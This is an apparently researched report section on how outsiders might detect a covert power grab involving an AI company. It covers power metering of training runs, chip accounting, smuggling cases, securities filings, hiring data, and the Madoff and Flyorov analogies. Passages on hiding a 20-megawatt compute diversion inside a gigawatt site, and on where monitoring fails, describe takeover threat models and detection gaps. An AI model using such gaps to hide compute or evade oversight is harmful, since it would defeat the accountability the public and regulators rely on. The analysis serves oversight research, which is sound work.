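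Utility records are more useful when combined with images. A building that looks like a warehouse but uses as much power as a smelter is worth inspecting. But the utility has no particular reason to make that comparison if the customer pays on time. The bill may also be in the name of a landlord whose tenant rents the computers to someone else. Outsiders can't make the comparison without the utility's cooperation, and a site that generates its own power may not appear in the utility's records.

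### Electrical distortion on nearby lines

In principle, an outsider could try to detect a data center through its effect on the surrounding grid. Power in the United States alternates 60 times a second in a smooth wave. Server power supplies, backup systems and variable-speed cooling motors draw current unevenly, which adds smaller waves at multiples of that frequency, called harmonics. Engineers measure their combined size as total harmonic distortion (THD):

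THD = √(I₂² + I₃² + I₄² + …) ÷ I₁ × 100%

Here I₁ is the current at 60 cycles a second, I₂ the current at 120, and so on. If the harmonics together amount to a twentieth of I₁, the distortion is 5 percent.

*Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) describes data centers as sending strong harmonics into the grid that supplies them, and warns that several data centers can interact to produce oscillations. Outsiders could therefore measure some effects away from the site. Tracing a distorted line back to an unknown site is much harder, because factories with electric arcs and overloaded magnetic equipment also distort the current. *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (2026) cites measurements taken at data centers' own distribution points, and notes that what can be observed depends on the equipment and the sensor's location. Even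 a correct identification would show only that power electronics were running nearby, because the distortion comes from converting the power, regardless of what the chips do with it.

### What a fast meter at the site can detect

Training leaves a recognizable pattern in a site's power use. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate for a fraction of a second, then pause to combine their results before starting again. Power falls by roughly 30 percent during each pause, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Chips answering users' questions don't share this rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

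Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a site's main supply could detect this rhythm. The rhythm is hard to detect because it drifts. Every chip waits for the slowest one, so an overheating processor or a congested network link can slow the whole run for minutes or hours. A test for one fixed frequency detected 98 percent of simulated runs with a steady rhythm but only 23 percent of those whose rhythm drifted moderately.

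Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that sonar operators use to follow a faint, shifting tone. It divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping slices and measures how strong each frequency is in each slice. It then searches for the path through the slices with the highest score:

Score = (total strength along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of slices

Strength is how far a frequency stands out from the typical level in its slice, measured on a logarithmic scale. The penalty lets the path follow a gradual drift but stops it from jumping between random peaks. A training run's score stays high as its rhythm shifts, whereas ordinary use of a model produces no continuous path to follow. In one simulated example without a main training run, the best path scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

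Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 recordings with a main training run and 200 without one at each level of drift. With the threshold set for a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the method detected every run when drift was moderate or lower, and 96 percent when it was most extreme. A site with no main training run would still set off about three false alarms a day, since a day contains 288 five-minute recordings. A test that combines the recordings over time raised only three alarms in 2,000 simulated days without such a run.

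The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent, because readings that far apart miss the rise and fall within each cycle. Public data recorded hourly is 7,200 times too slow. An operator can disguise training, but most of the methods Kimpson and colleagues tried either failed or wasted a lot of computing.

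All of these detection rates come from simulated data. The training part of the simulation uses published measurements of real hardware, but full-scale recordings from data centers are proprietary, so nobody outside could compare the simulation with them in detail. The part that represents ordinary use of models is weaker, since Kimpson and colleagues built it themselves and haven't checked it against real recordings. Experiments on single processors can't validate the simulation either, because the large power swings come from many chips pausing together. One fully loaded chip varied its power by only about 0.4 percent in time with training.

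In 2024 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged that classifying work by its power use would probably be difficult if a government was trying to cheat. The simulations suggest, however, that a simple meter may be enough to make one important distinction, as long as the inspector chooses the meter and the operator can't tamper with it. Journalists and rival companies have no right to attach a meter to an AI company's power supply, so they would need a law, a treaty or the company's consent.

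Even with a meter, outsiders might be looking for the wrong thing. The method was designed to detect large training runs at a site whose operator had promised only to run models. At a leading AI company, training is normal. A power grab may also rely on an existing model, with thousands of copies planning, writing persuasive messages or looking for security flaws. That work is inference, which the method treats as harmless. It can flag some kinds of inference, such as large batches of repeated tests, but only because their pattern of electricity use resembles that of training.

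### Twenty megawatts inside a gigawatt

Suppose a company's leaders divert 2 percent of a data center's 1,000 megawatts of IT power. At 130 megawatts per 100,000 H100s, those 20 megawatts could run about 15,000 H100s. Colossus 2, the largest site in Epoch AI's database, has newer chips that provide the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s from 1,246 megawatts of IT power. At that rate, 20 megawatts would provide the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s.

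If the group put those 20 megawatts in a separate building, outsiders would probably find it, because data centers become recognizable from above at half that size. The building would also need its own power supply, which would leave a record, either an application to a utility or a permit for generators.

The same computing would be hard to detect from the existing site's electricity use. At the usual 60 to 80 percent of capacity, the site would draw 600 to 800 megawatts on average. If the diverted chips had been idle, using them might raise the total from 700 megawatts to at most 720, an increase of less than 3 percent and well within the normal range. To push the total from 700 megawatts above that range, the hidden work would have to add more than 100 megawatts, which is the draw of about 77,000 H100s. A utility that knew the site's usual pattern of use well might notice a smaller change,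 but a new customer contract or a hot week would explain it just as well.

If the chips were already busy, switching them to a new job might not change the site's total electricity use. Even a fast meter would help little, because inference would give it nothing to detect and the rest of the site would drown out the rhythm of a training run. In their simulations, Kimpson and colleagues include four small training runs as ordinary background, each using 1.25 percent of the peak computing power, and set the alarm threshold to ignore them.

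The size of the whole site therefore matters more than the size of the diversion. Fifteen thousand H100s would be conspicuous at a university but negligible at the largest data centers, which are the ones a leading AI company uses.

### Unusual power use that deserves a closer look

Electricity use is more informative when it contradicts something a company has said. If a site that is supposedly empty, unfinished or shut down draws 20 megawatts for months, the draw stands out because the expected figure is close to zero. The utility would see this first, but thermal images or steam from the cooling towers might reveal it to outsiders. How long the draw lasts matters, because builders test power and cooling equipment before a site opens, and those tests can use a lot of electricity. The power could also be going to a tenant with an unrelated business. Neither explanation is hard to check by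 asking the owner who is using the power.

Generator permits can also suggest that a company has more computing than it declares. A company that declares 100 megawatts of IT power needs about 120 to 140 megawatts in total at peak, including cooling and other overheads. If its permits cover 300 megawatts of gas turbines intended for continuous use, those turbines could power more than twice the computing it declared. But the extra turbines may be spares for maintenance, or the company may plan to expand or sell power to the grid. Backup generators are weaker evidence still, because a careful operator installs more than it expects to run.

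On-site power is also becoming more common, which will make this clue less useful. Howland reports that some grid operators have recently proposed rules for large customers that bring their own generating capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that such policies could make off-grid generation look normal. Turbines still need fuel and usually a permit, so a gas supplier and an environmental agency would have some of the evidence that a utility would otherwise hold.

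A subtler sign is a site using more power than its known chips can account for. If those chips need 120 megawatts, including cooling, and the site steadily draws 200, somebody is running other equipment there. Detecting this requires a reliable list of chips as well as a meter reading, and the chips may be easier to track than the power use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of hoping to detect secret data centers, because only a few companies can make the chips.

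## Purchases of chips and equipment, and the money behind them

A group that wants new computing capacity has to get its chips, directly or through a middleman, from very few suppliers. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Outsiders can therefore estimate reasonably well how many AI chips exist. Working out who has them is harder, though tracing the money spent on them sometimes helps.

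### Counting the world's AI chips

Chip accounting compares estimated production with what outsiders can attribute to known companies:

Unexplained remainder = chips produced − chips traced to named owners

The production figure comes from the sellers' financial reports. Nvidia reports its data center revenue every quarter. Epoch AI divides the part that comes from computing hardware among chip models, mostly based on what Nvidia tells investors, and then uses estimated prices to convert that revenue into numbers of chips. For Google's own chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them.

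Koopmanschap and Barten took their totals from this work. Of 20.2 million "chips" worldwide, they count 15.7 million as traced to a named company. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million belong to "other" owners, some known and some not.

Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), it attributes about 5 million of these H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, to Google. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent, or about 14.3 million. CoreWeave, the largest of the specialist companies that rent out AI chips, had about 850,000, and xAI had about 550,000, which brings the total traced to these seven companies to about 15.7 million.

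Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is very loose, since it allows for a cluster about ten times the size of the one used for Grok 4.

The count is also a year old. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s, a tenth of all the computing power in the 2025 count. If outsiders still can't name the owners of 22 percent of the total, the amount with no known owner is now much larger than the equivalent of 4.5 million H100s.

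### What the remainder can hide

Most of the figures for "traced" chips are estimates of market share, rather than the result of following chips to their owners. Epoch AI, for example, attributes about 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue to Microsoft, a figure based on analysts' estimates and checked against Microsoft's capital spending. If Microsoft put some of its chips in a secret building, its estimated total would already include them, and the unexplained remainder would not change.

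For xAI, Epoch AI instead counts the chips at xAI's two large data centers around Memphis. A secret xAI cluster elsewhere would therefore be counted under "other", where someone might at least notice unexplained chips. Chip accounting can limit how many chips an unknown buyer could have, but it is a poor way to find chips hidden by known buyers, which include all the leading AI companies and their cloud providers.

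Errors in the production figure can also be larger than any plausible hidden cluster. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a margin of about 1.5 times in either direction. These errors partly cancel out in the world total, but a 5 percent error in that total would still be a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that until April 15, 2026, the database didn't subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category, which therefore included about a million H100-equivalents that didn't exist.

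Even if the unexplained remainder is calculated correctly, it has many innocent explanations. Dozens of smaller cloud companies own AI chips. National computing projects outside the United States accounted for 15 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, and Tesla reported having the equivalent of 120,000 H100s. Some buyers have a lawful reason for secrecy. *U.S. Spy Agencies Experience $9 Billion AI Chip Reality Check*, a trade-press article, relays a New York Times report about a secret budget initiative to buy advanced Nvidia systems for American intelligence agencies. Many chips have also been sold but are not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating, assuming that installation takes one quarter of a year. The difference of about 4 million is nearly as large as the remainder.

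The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a much more hopeful figure. In its scenario, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China agree to regulate AI together and locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most of these are in data centers too large to hide, and the two governments trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Auditors in the factories then track new chips.

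This estimate assumes government powers that outsiders lack. A journalist can't demand Nvidia's customer list or send an auditor to a factory. Governments don't routinely have all this information either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing power without something like a "know your customer" scheme, which would make sellers check who their customers are. The missing 1.5 percent would still have been about 300,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or three times the size of the Grok 4 cluster.

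### Chips that did go missing

Smuggling is a real-world test of how well outsiders can track chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about as much computing capacity as xAI had at the time.

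Epoch AI estimated the number of these chips by scaling up from alleged cases, not by subtracting one total from another. Prosecutors and investigative journalists had alleged that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled or missing, and Epoch AI increased this figure to allow for undetected cases. It assumed, based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, that about a quarter of the smuggling had come to light, though the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

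As a check, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by their likely sales. This gave about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the allegations. The two results are reasonably close, but smugglers are in one respect easier to find than plotters, because they advertise to get customers. Epoch AI notes that journalists have more trouble learning about schemes in which the final user arranges the import itself.

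The closest case to chip accounting is that of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, while Nvidia counted servers equivalent to about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of 50,000 is suspicious, but it doesn't show where the chips went, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none reached China. Finding the gap also required import figures and an inventory by the supplier, and few outsiders could get such an inventory.

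In another case, the Justice Department accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company, which allegedly passed most of them on to China. According to the indictment, servers worth $510 million went to China in April and May 2025. The public learned of the charges only in 2026, well after officials had put a hold on shipments to the buyer. The buyer's lack of space to store or use everything it ordered could have alerted an outsider earlier. A company that buys thousands of servers but has no data center is suspicious, although it may only be a reseller.

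Outsiders can find discrepancies between countries' trade statistics without an inside source. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such gaps can also arise when goods pass through a third country or when customs offices classify them differently. Epoch AI published this comparison in September 2026, more than eight months after the period ended.

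Customs data are better at showing which country has the chips than which company. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. A secret cluster belonging to an American company would probably be there too, so the national total would look normal.

Satellite images would probably miss a site with a thousand chips, but procurement records can reveal much smaller purchases. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, trade data and corporate data to show how restricted chips reached their users. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts and came through companies without the usual credentials.

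The purchases were traceable because public institutions had left records of their contracts, but a private company buying for itself doesn't have to advertise for bids. Reading such records can also take a long time. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) cites a February 2026 report on thousands of Chinese military requests for proposals, the newest of which were already more than a year old. Such requests show only what a buyer wants, which may differ from what it gets.

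### Robots, drones and laboratory equipment

A group that can't get physical force through an army or a police service has to buy or make robots, drones and weapons. Some of these purchases leave public records in the United States, but the rules on what must be recorded are inconsistent.

| Purchase | Public record | Usual delay | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and parts from abroad | Manifests of sea cargo, which data companies resell | Days to weeks | Air freight; the names of importers who ask for confidentiality |
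| Drones | Aviation waivers for unusual flights | Weeks after approval | Drones that stay in storage |
| Laboratory equipment | National import and export totals | About five weeks after the month ends | The buyer's name; most domestic sales |
| Firearms | List of licensed dealers and manufacturers | Monthly | Most individual sales |
| Private security | State licenses; some companies' reports on protecting executives | Up to a year for spending | Most clients and the guards' instructions |
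| Federal contracts | The government's spending database | Days for most agencies, 90 days for the military | Classified work and many subcontractors |

Licensing rules are strictest for things that are dangerous in themselves, but a plot might mostly need ordinary goods. Anyone can buy industrial robots without a license, and a company that makes warehouse robots has good reason to buy motors, batteries and cameras by the thousand. Laboratories that work with the most dangerous pathogens must register with the federal government, but the government keeps the list confidential. Most standard laboratory equipment needs no license unless the seller exports it.

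A purchase is more informative when it doesn't fit the buyer's business. An order for ten thousand motors would be normal for an AI company with a robotics division, but would call for an explanation from one that sells only software. If the company imported the motors in its own name, a sea-cargo manifest could reveal the purchase within weeks. If it bought them from an American distributor, the manifest would show the distributor's order, which would look routine.

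Spending on private security is a weak signal because the heads of large AI companies receive threats and have good reason to hire guards. Listed companies report what they spend on protecting their top executives, usually once a year, but outsiders can't tell from a larger bill whether the guards are protecting a house or preparing to seize a building.

Government contracts matter most if the group relies on diversion and needs the state's forces. The federal database lists the agency, supplier and value of most unclassified contracts, with a short description of each. An outsider could notice that one AI company had begun supplying several military commands in quick succession. A contract's entry normally wouldn't show who can change the model's instructions after delivery, which is what matters for a secret loyalty. If a cloud company or defense contractor resold the model, the AI company's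 name might not appear.

### What securities filings disclose and omit

Large companies listed on American stock exchanges must publish their accounts within 40 days of the end of a quarter and 60 days of the end of a financial year, and must report certain major events within four business days. These deadlines are short compared with an 18-month plot, but the filings rarely describe what individual computers do, because the rules exist to help investors judge a company's value.

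CoreWeave is unusually open because renting out computers is almost its whole business. Its March 2025 filing for a stock market listing reported 53,000 graphics processors and 70 megawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 processors and 360 megawatts a year later. Epoch AI divided the added capacity by the number of added processors and got 1,472 watts per processor, close to its independent estimate for H100s.

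CoreWeave's 2025 quarterly results gave its power capacity, which rose from 420 megawatts in the first quarter to 850 in the fourth, but not its number of chips. Epoch AI inferred that number from Nvidia's sales mix. To check this estimate, it calculated what the chips would have earned at typical rental prices with 80 percent of them in use. The calculation gave $4.93 billion, and CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

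This kind of check could expose a large secret project that used the chips without paying, since those chips would earn no rent. But the 90 percent interval for expected revenue ran from $4.65 billion to $5.23 billion, about 6 percent either way, and even that range takes the rental prices and the share of chips in use as given. If somebody secretly took 2 percent of the chips, CoreWeave's revenue would still look normal. The check would also miss an AI company that rented chips for a secret purpose and paid its bills, because its payments would add to the cloud provider's revenue like any other customer's.

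Even frequent disclosures can be vague. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia told investors that its five largest cloud and internet customers provided slightly more than half of its data center revenue, but it gave no breakdown by company. In several earlier quarters, it had given a figure for "large cloud service providers", a category that Epoch AI thinks left out Meta. Epoch AI had to reconcile the two definitions before it could estimate what each company had bought.

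The big cloud companies report their total capital spending but not how much of it goes to AI chips. Amazon's figure includes warehouses for its retail business, and Google's includes data centers full of chips it designed itself. An outsider can see that Google spent about $90 billion in 2025, but its accounts don't break that down by building. Companies that haven't sold securities to the public disclose even less.

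### The cost of a secret data center

A secret data center with 100 megawatts of IT power would cost about $3.8 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion in capital costs per gigawatt. Of that $38 billion, $26 billion pays for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility connections. With Nvidia's GB200 chips, the site would provide the equivalent of about 121,000 H100s, slightly more than the Grok 4 cluster.

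| Company | Capital spending | Per quarter | $3.8 billion as a share of one quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About $110 billion in 2025 | $27.5 billion | 14% |
| Google | About $90 billion in 2025 | $22.5 billion | 17% |
| Meta | $72 billion in 2025 | $18 billion | 21% |
| CoreWeave | Forecast for the first quarter of 2026 | $6–7 billion | 54–63% |

The first three quarterly figures are averages, and the shares are probably smaller now. Epoch AI found that spending on AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of US economic output in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share.

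The group could also spread the cost evenly over 18 months, which would bring it to about $630 million a quarter, or 2.3 percent of Microsoft's average. CoreWeave forecast capital spending of $30 billion to $35 billion for 2026, and that $5 billion range was larger than the whole cost of the site.

An independent group would find it much harder to hide $3.8 billion, because it would need investors or lenders, who would ask what they were paying for. A small group inside a giant company could easily hide the spending in the company's total, but the finance department, the board and the auditors may have to approve it. Outsiders depend on those people to ask questions, and the public accounts won't show whether they did.

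A company that diverted chips it was already paying for would need no new capital, and its total spending wouldn't change. The 15,000 H100s in the earlier example of a 20-megawatt diversion would cost about $260 million a year to rent at $2 an hour each. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, so a diversion of that size would use roughly half a percent of its computing budget.

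### Lenders, owners, lobbyists and traders

Lenders have a financial reason to look closely at the companies that borrow from them. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of the five largest cloud and internet companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Companies in that position have to draw on savings or raise money from outside. Some borrow against their chips, and American lenders usually register their claims on such equipment in public state records. These records can reveal a previously unknown link between a borrower and a lender, though they often describe the equipment only in general terms.

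Companies also finance data centers through special-purpose companies, each of which exists to own one project and keep its debts separate. Epoch AI notes that outside investors share ownership of some of xAI's data centers this way, and that Meta's Hyperion site will have a similar arrangement. Because this is a common way to raise money in the industry, an unfamiliar company with one large building and no employees is not necessarily a front, even if it looks like one.

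Finding out who is behind such a company can be difficult. Delaware, where many American businesses incorporate, doesn't require founders to name the owners. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from a rule that would have made them report their real owners to a non-public government register. Britain does publish the names of people with significant control over its companies. An investor who passes 5 percent of a listed American company's shares and may want influence must file a notice within five business days.

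Some kinds of political spending are disclosed more fully than others. Lobbyists in Washington report to Congress within 20 days of the end of each quarter, naming their clients and the issues they worked on. Election campaigns and the committees that support them report their donors, but some nonprofit groups can spend money on politics without naming theirs. A sudden increase in an AI company's lobbying would be visible within about four months. But it could easily have an innocent explanation, since AI companies have good reason to lobby when governments are considering laws about AI.

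Outsiders would probably learn little from unusual trading. Somebody who expected a seizure of power could bet on falling share prices beforehand, but outsiders generally see only prices and volumes, while brokers and regulators can identify the traders. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many people suspected that terrorists had profited from a surge in bets against United Airlines. The commission that investigated the attacks found that a single American institutional investor with no conceivable ties to al-Qaeda had placed 95 percent of the bets made on September 6, as part of a strategy that also involved buying shares in American Airlines. People planning a coup would also have good reason not to trade, because they would expect a prize much larger than a profit on shares.

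### Bernard Madoff and the warnings that regulators had

Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money instead of real profits. Harry Markopolos, who worked for a rival investment firm in Boston, detected the fraud from the outside. He gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, a written warning in May 2000, but the scheme did not collapse until December 2008.

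Markopolos could become suspicious without a leaked document because funds that fed money to Madoff published their monthly returns and described the strategy, which was to buy shares in large American companies and use options to limit the losses. Returns from such a strategy should rise and fall at least partly with the market. But as Markopolos told the SEC in 2005, one of these funds had reported only seven losing months in fourteen and a half years, and the worst was a loss of 0.55 percent. Markopolos also calculated that Madoff was managing so much money that the strategy would have needed more options than the market had.

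The 2005 submission, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud," listed about 30 warning signs. By then Markopolos was drawing on conversations with people in the industry as well as public figures, but his central argument was still arithmetic. The argument was unusually strong because the returns were close to impossible for an honest fund using that strategy. An AI company's large chip order or new lobbying office is far easier to explain innocently.

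In 2009 the SEC's inspector general reported on how the agency had missed Madoff's fraud. The report found that the SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had examined or investigated him several times, but had never properly checked whether the trades took place. Staff who handled the 2005 submission were skeptical from the start, partly because Markopolos was neither an insider nor an investor. Many of them also knew too little about options to follow his argument, and Madoff was respected on Wall Street.

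Markopolos had detected the fraud by 2000 but had not exposed it. Exposure now depended only on someone with the power to intervene, and that took another eight and a half years.

A simple check could have ended the scheme sooner. In 2006 Madoff gave SEC investigators his account number at the central depository that records who holds American shares. He later told the inspector general that he had expected them to call the depository and discover that the shares weren't there. They didn't follow up, and the fraud continued until the financial crisis, when clients asked for more money than he had.

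## Hiring, departures and silence in scientific publishing

A company that buys robots or rents more chips also needs people who can use them, and people leave public records too. Employers advertise jobs, employees describe their work online, and the US government publishes applications for work visas. These records often show which fields a company is moving into better than its accounts do. But they are poor at revealing a project that involves only a few people, and AI is reducing the number of people a project needs.

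### Advertisements, visas and profiles

Job advertisements are the earliest of these traces because they appear before the project has its staff. An employer has to say enough about the work to attract the right applicants without telling rivals too much. A study summarized by George Mason University (2024) found that employers were willing to disclose more to attract technical staff and senior managers, but not to attract cleaners or kitchen workers. The effect was much stronger at companies whose patents built on existing knowledge than at those whose patents explored new areas. The researchers speculated that the more radical innovators had too much to lose by revealing their plans, and plotters would have even more to lose.

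Software can now process job advertisements in bulk. *Beyond Job Titles* (2026) analyzed 36,081 early-career postings by grouping descriptions with similar meanings, using statistics to identify how the groups differed, and using a language model to explain the differences. The method detected month-to-month changes in the kinds of projects employers advertised. However, most of the postings were for internships, and many monthly samples were small. Checking the model's quotations against the advertisements confirmed that the quoted words appeared in them, but not that the model had interpreted them correctly.

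A job advertisement also shows only what an employer wants. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026), a study of privacy jobs, treats postings as signs of what an institution intends, because they over-represent highly skilled work and may not lead to a hire.

Work-visa records are more specific. An American employer must file an application with the Department of Labor before hiring a foreign specialist on an H-1B visa, and the department publishes the data every quarter. Each entry lists the employer, job title, pay and work address, so an unfamiliar address could point to an office or laboratory that the company hasn't announced. Employers can file up to six months before the job starts, so the record may become public before the person arrives. But the data leave out citizens and permanent residents, and AI companies give many of their researchers and engineers the same uninformative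 title, "member of technical staff."

Professional profiles show who took a job and where they worked before. Even people with secret jobs reveal a lot in them. In 2013 ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances, described how job seekers had listed the names of National Security Agency programs on LinkedIn, although the agency's guidelines told them not to. But an employer can tell its staff to remove such details. *Federal workers are advertising their security clearances on LinkedIn* (Taylor, 2022) cites a report that Britain's defense ministry had told its workforce to delete information about their clearances, for fear of Chinese spies. An AI company could give the same instruction for the same reason.

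### Projects that staffing data gave away

Hiring helped expose Apple's undisclosed attempt to build a car. In February 2015 the battery maker A123 Systems sued Apple for poaching its engineers, which it said had begun around June 2014. Journalists searching LinkedIn found that Apple had also recruited specialists from the car industry, including the former head of Mercedes-Benz's North American research arm. This evidence of a vehicle project emerged about eight months after the alleged poaching began, and more than two years before Apple's chief executive publicly confirmed that the company was working on self-driving technology. Insiders were also talking to newspapers at the time. The hires couldn't show whether Apple would ever sell a car, and the company abandoned the project in 2024.

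Apple had to recruit openly because it knew little about cars. An AI company that wanted to build drones might also have to recruit openly, but one that wanted to plan a coup with its own models would already employ the people who understood them.

Outsiders can detect a change of direction by tracking a company's existing employees, even if it hires no one. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had reassigned most of the scientists who wrote its original papers on AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. According to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, the newspaper combined an analysis of recent job moves with inside sources. The published papers supplied a list of names to follow. The moves had taken place over the previous year, so the earliest were up to a year old when the public learned of the pattern. The explanation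 was ordinary. As Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, staff had moved to Gemini, Google's main AI model, and to work on enzymes, genomics, nuclear fusion and drug discovery.

Nolan's article is mainly about a much larger analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Zeki compiled the data in August 2026, and the article appeared on August 27, so the analysis added little delay. Zeki compared the specialties of people who had joined and left DeepMind over the previous 12 months, and found that the company was losing ground in language models and gaining it in robotics. Language models and systems that also handle images or sound were together the specialty of 19.2 percent of leavers but 15.6 percent of joiners. An outsider worried about a private robot force would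 want to know about the gain in robotics, but DeepMind has a commercial reason to hire roboticists and competes with Nvidia for them.

Zeki's data cover an average of about 2,090 people per company, so a secret team of 20 would be only about 1 percent of the total. Public information may also miss some staff. The analysis excludes executives, who would be the most likely plotters, and non-technical staff, such as the lawyers who might object to a plot.

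Outsiders can easily notice when people leave an AI company, but it is hard for them to tell why. In August 2026 DeepMind lost its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three other prominent researchers, who left to start a company. On the same afternoon its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he would hand over day-to-day control. Current and former employees who spoke to Nolan blamed the recent departures on low morale, frustration over Google's position in the AI race, and rivals' offers of cash and shares, though someone looking for signs of a power struggle could easily have seen one in these events. DeepMind hired about 12 people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only two for every one who left in the third quarter of 2026.

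People who leave may also be unable to say why. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration at DeepMind's London offices over legally binding limits on what employees can say. A former employee's silence is therefore weak evidence either way.

### Georgy Flyorov and the missing papers

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred the existence of a secret weapons project from a lack of published research. Two years earlier he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. Nuclear splitting, or fission, was then one of the most exciting subjects in physics. Flyorov was serving as a Red Army lieutenant when some recent foreign journals reached him, according to Scientific Russia's popular account, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He found no new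 work on nuclear physics in the American journals and concluded that the United States had a secret project. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union start its own.

Flyorov was right, and his reasoning was good. He knew the field well enough to know what should have been in the journals, a whole subject had disappeared at once, and physicists had no commercial reason to stop publishing on it. But the signal reached him late. American physicists had begun voluntarily withholding papers on fission in 1940, at first as a precaution. The historian David Holloway explains in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* that President Roosevelt gave the go-ahead to explore a bomb only in October 1941. A reader who drew Flyorov's conclusion in the summer of 1940 would therefore have been too early.

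Holloway's history, *Stalin and the Bomb*, gives Flyorov's letter a smaller part than popular accounts do, which tend to present it as a turning point. A 1995 review of the book in The New York Review of Books notes that it isn't clear whether the letter would have made a difference by itself. Flyorov had already failed to convince his colleagues and government officials.

Soviet intelligence had better evidence six months before he wrote. In October 1941 a spy in Britain passed on the MAUD report, in which British government scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible. The Soviet government did nothing with it at first. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin did not order a study of whether a uranium bomb was possible until September 28, 1942, after further intelligence about German work had arrived. Högselius and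 Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* likewise credits secret reports with prompting the Kremlin's interest.

Flyorov could infer from the missing journal papers that a bomb project existed, but not how a bomb would work or how soon anyone could build one. Those details came from espionage. The MAUD report, which Soviet spies obtained, estimated that a bomb would take about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium, proposed a way to produce it, and put the time needed at two to three years. When Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the Soviet project, read the report in late 1942, he wrote that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

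### Missing papers at AI companies

AI companies have a commercial reason to keep their research to themselves. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the Financial Times interviewed seven current and former scientists and reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had made it harder to publish papers. The changes included stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, so that competitors couldn't benefit from them. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. An outsider looking for missing work couldn't tell a delayed paper from a suppressed one until the embargo ended, and six months is a third of an 18-month plot.

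The wider decline began earlier and has been gradual. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry-funded papers rose from less than 2 percent of AI papers in 2015 to more than 11 percent in 2020, and that their share has since fallen by 14 percent. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and found that the share of papers with an industry author had dropped since its peak between 2018 and 2021. Competition is enough to explain this slow, industry-wide decline, which is very different from the sudden silence that Flyorov noticed.

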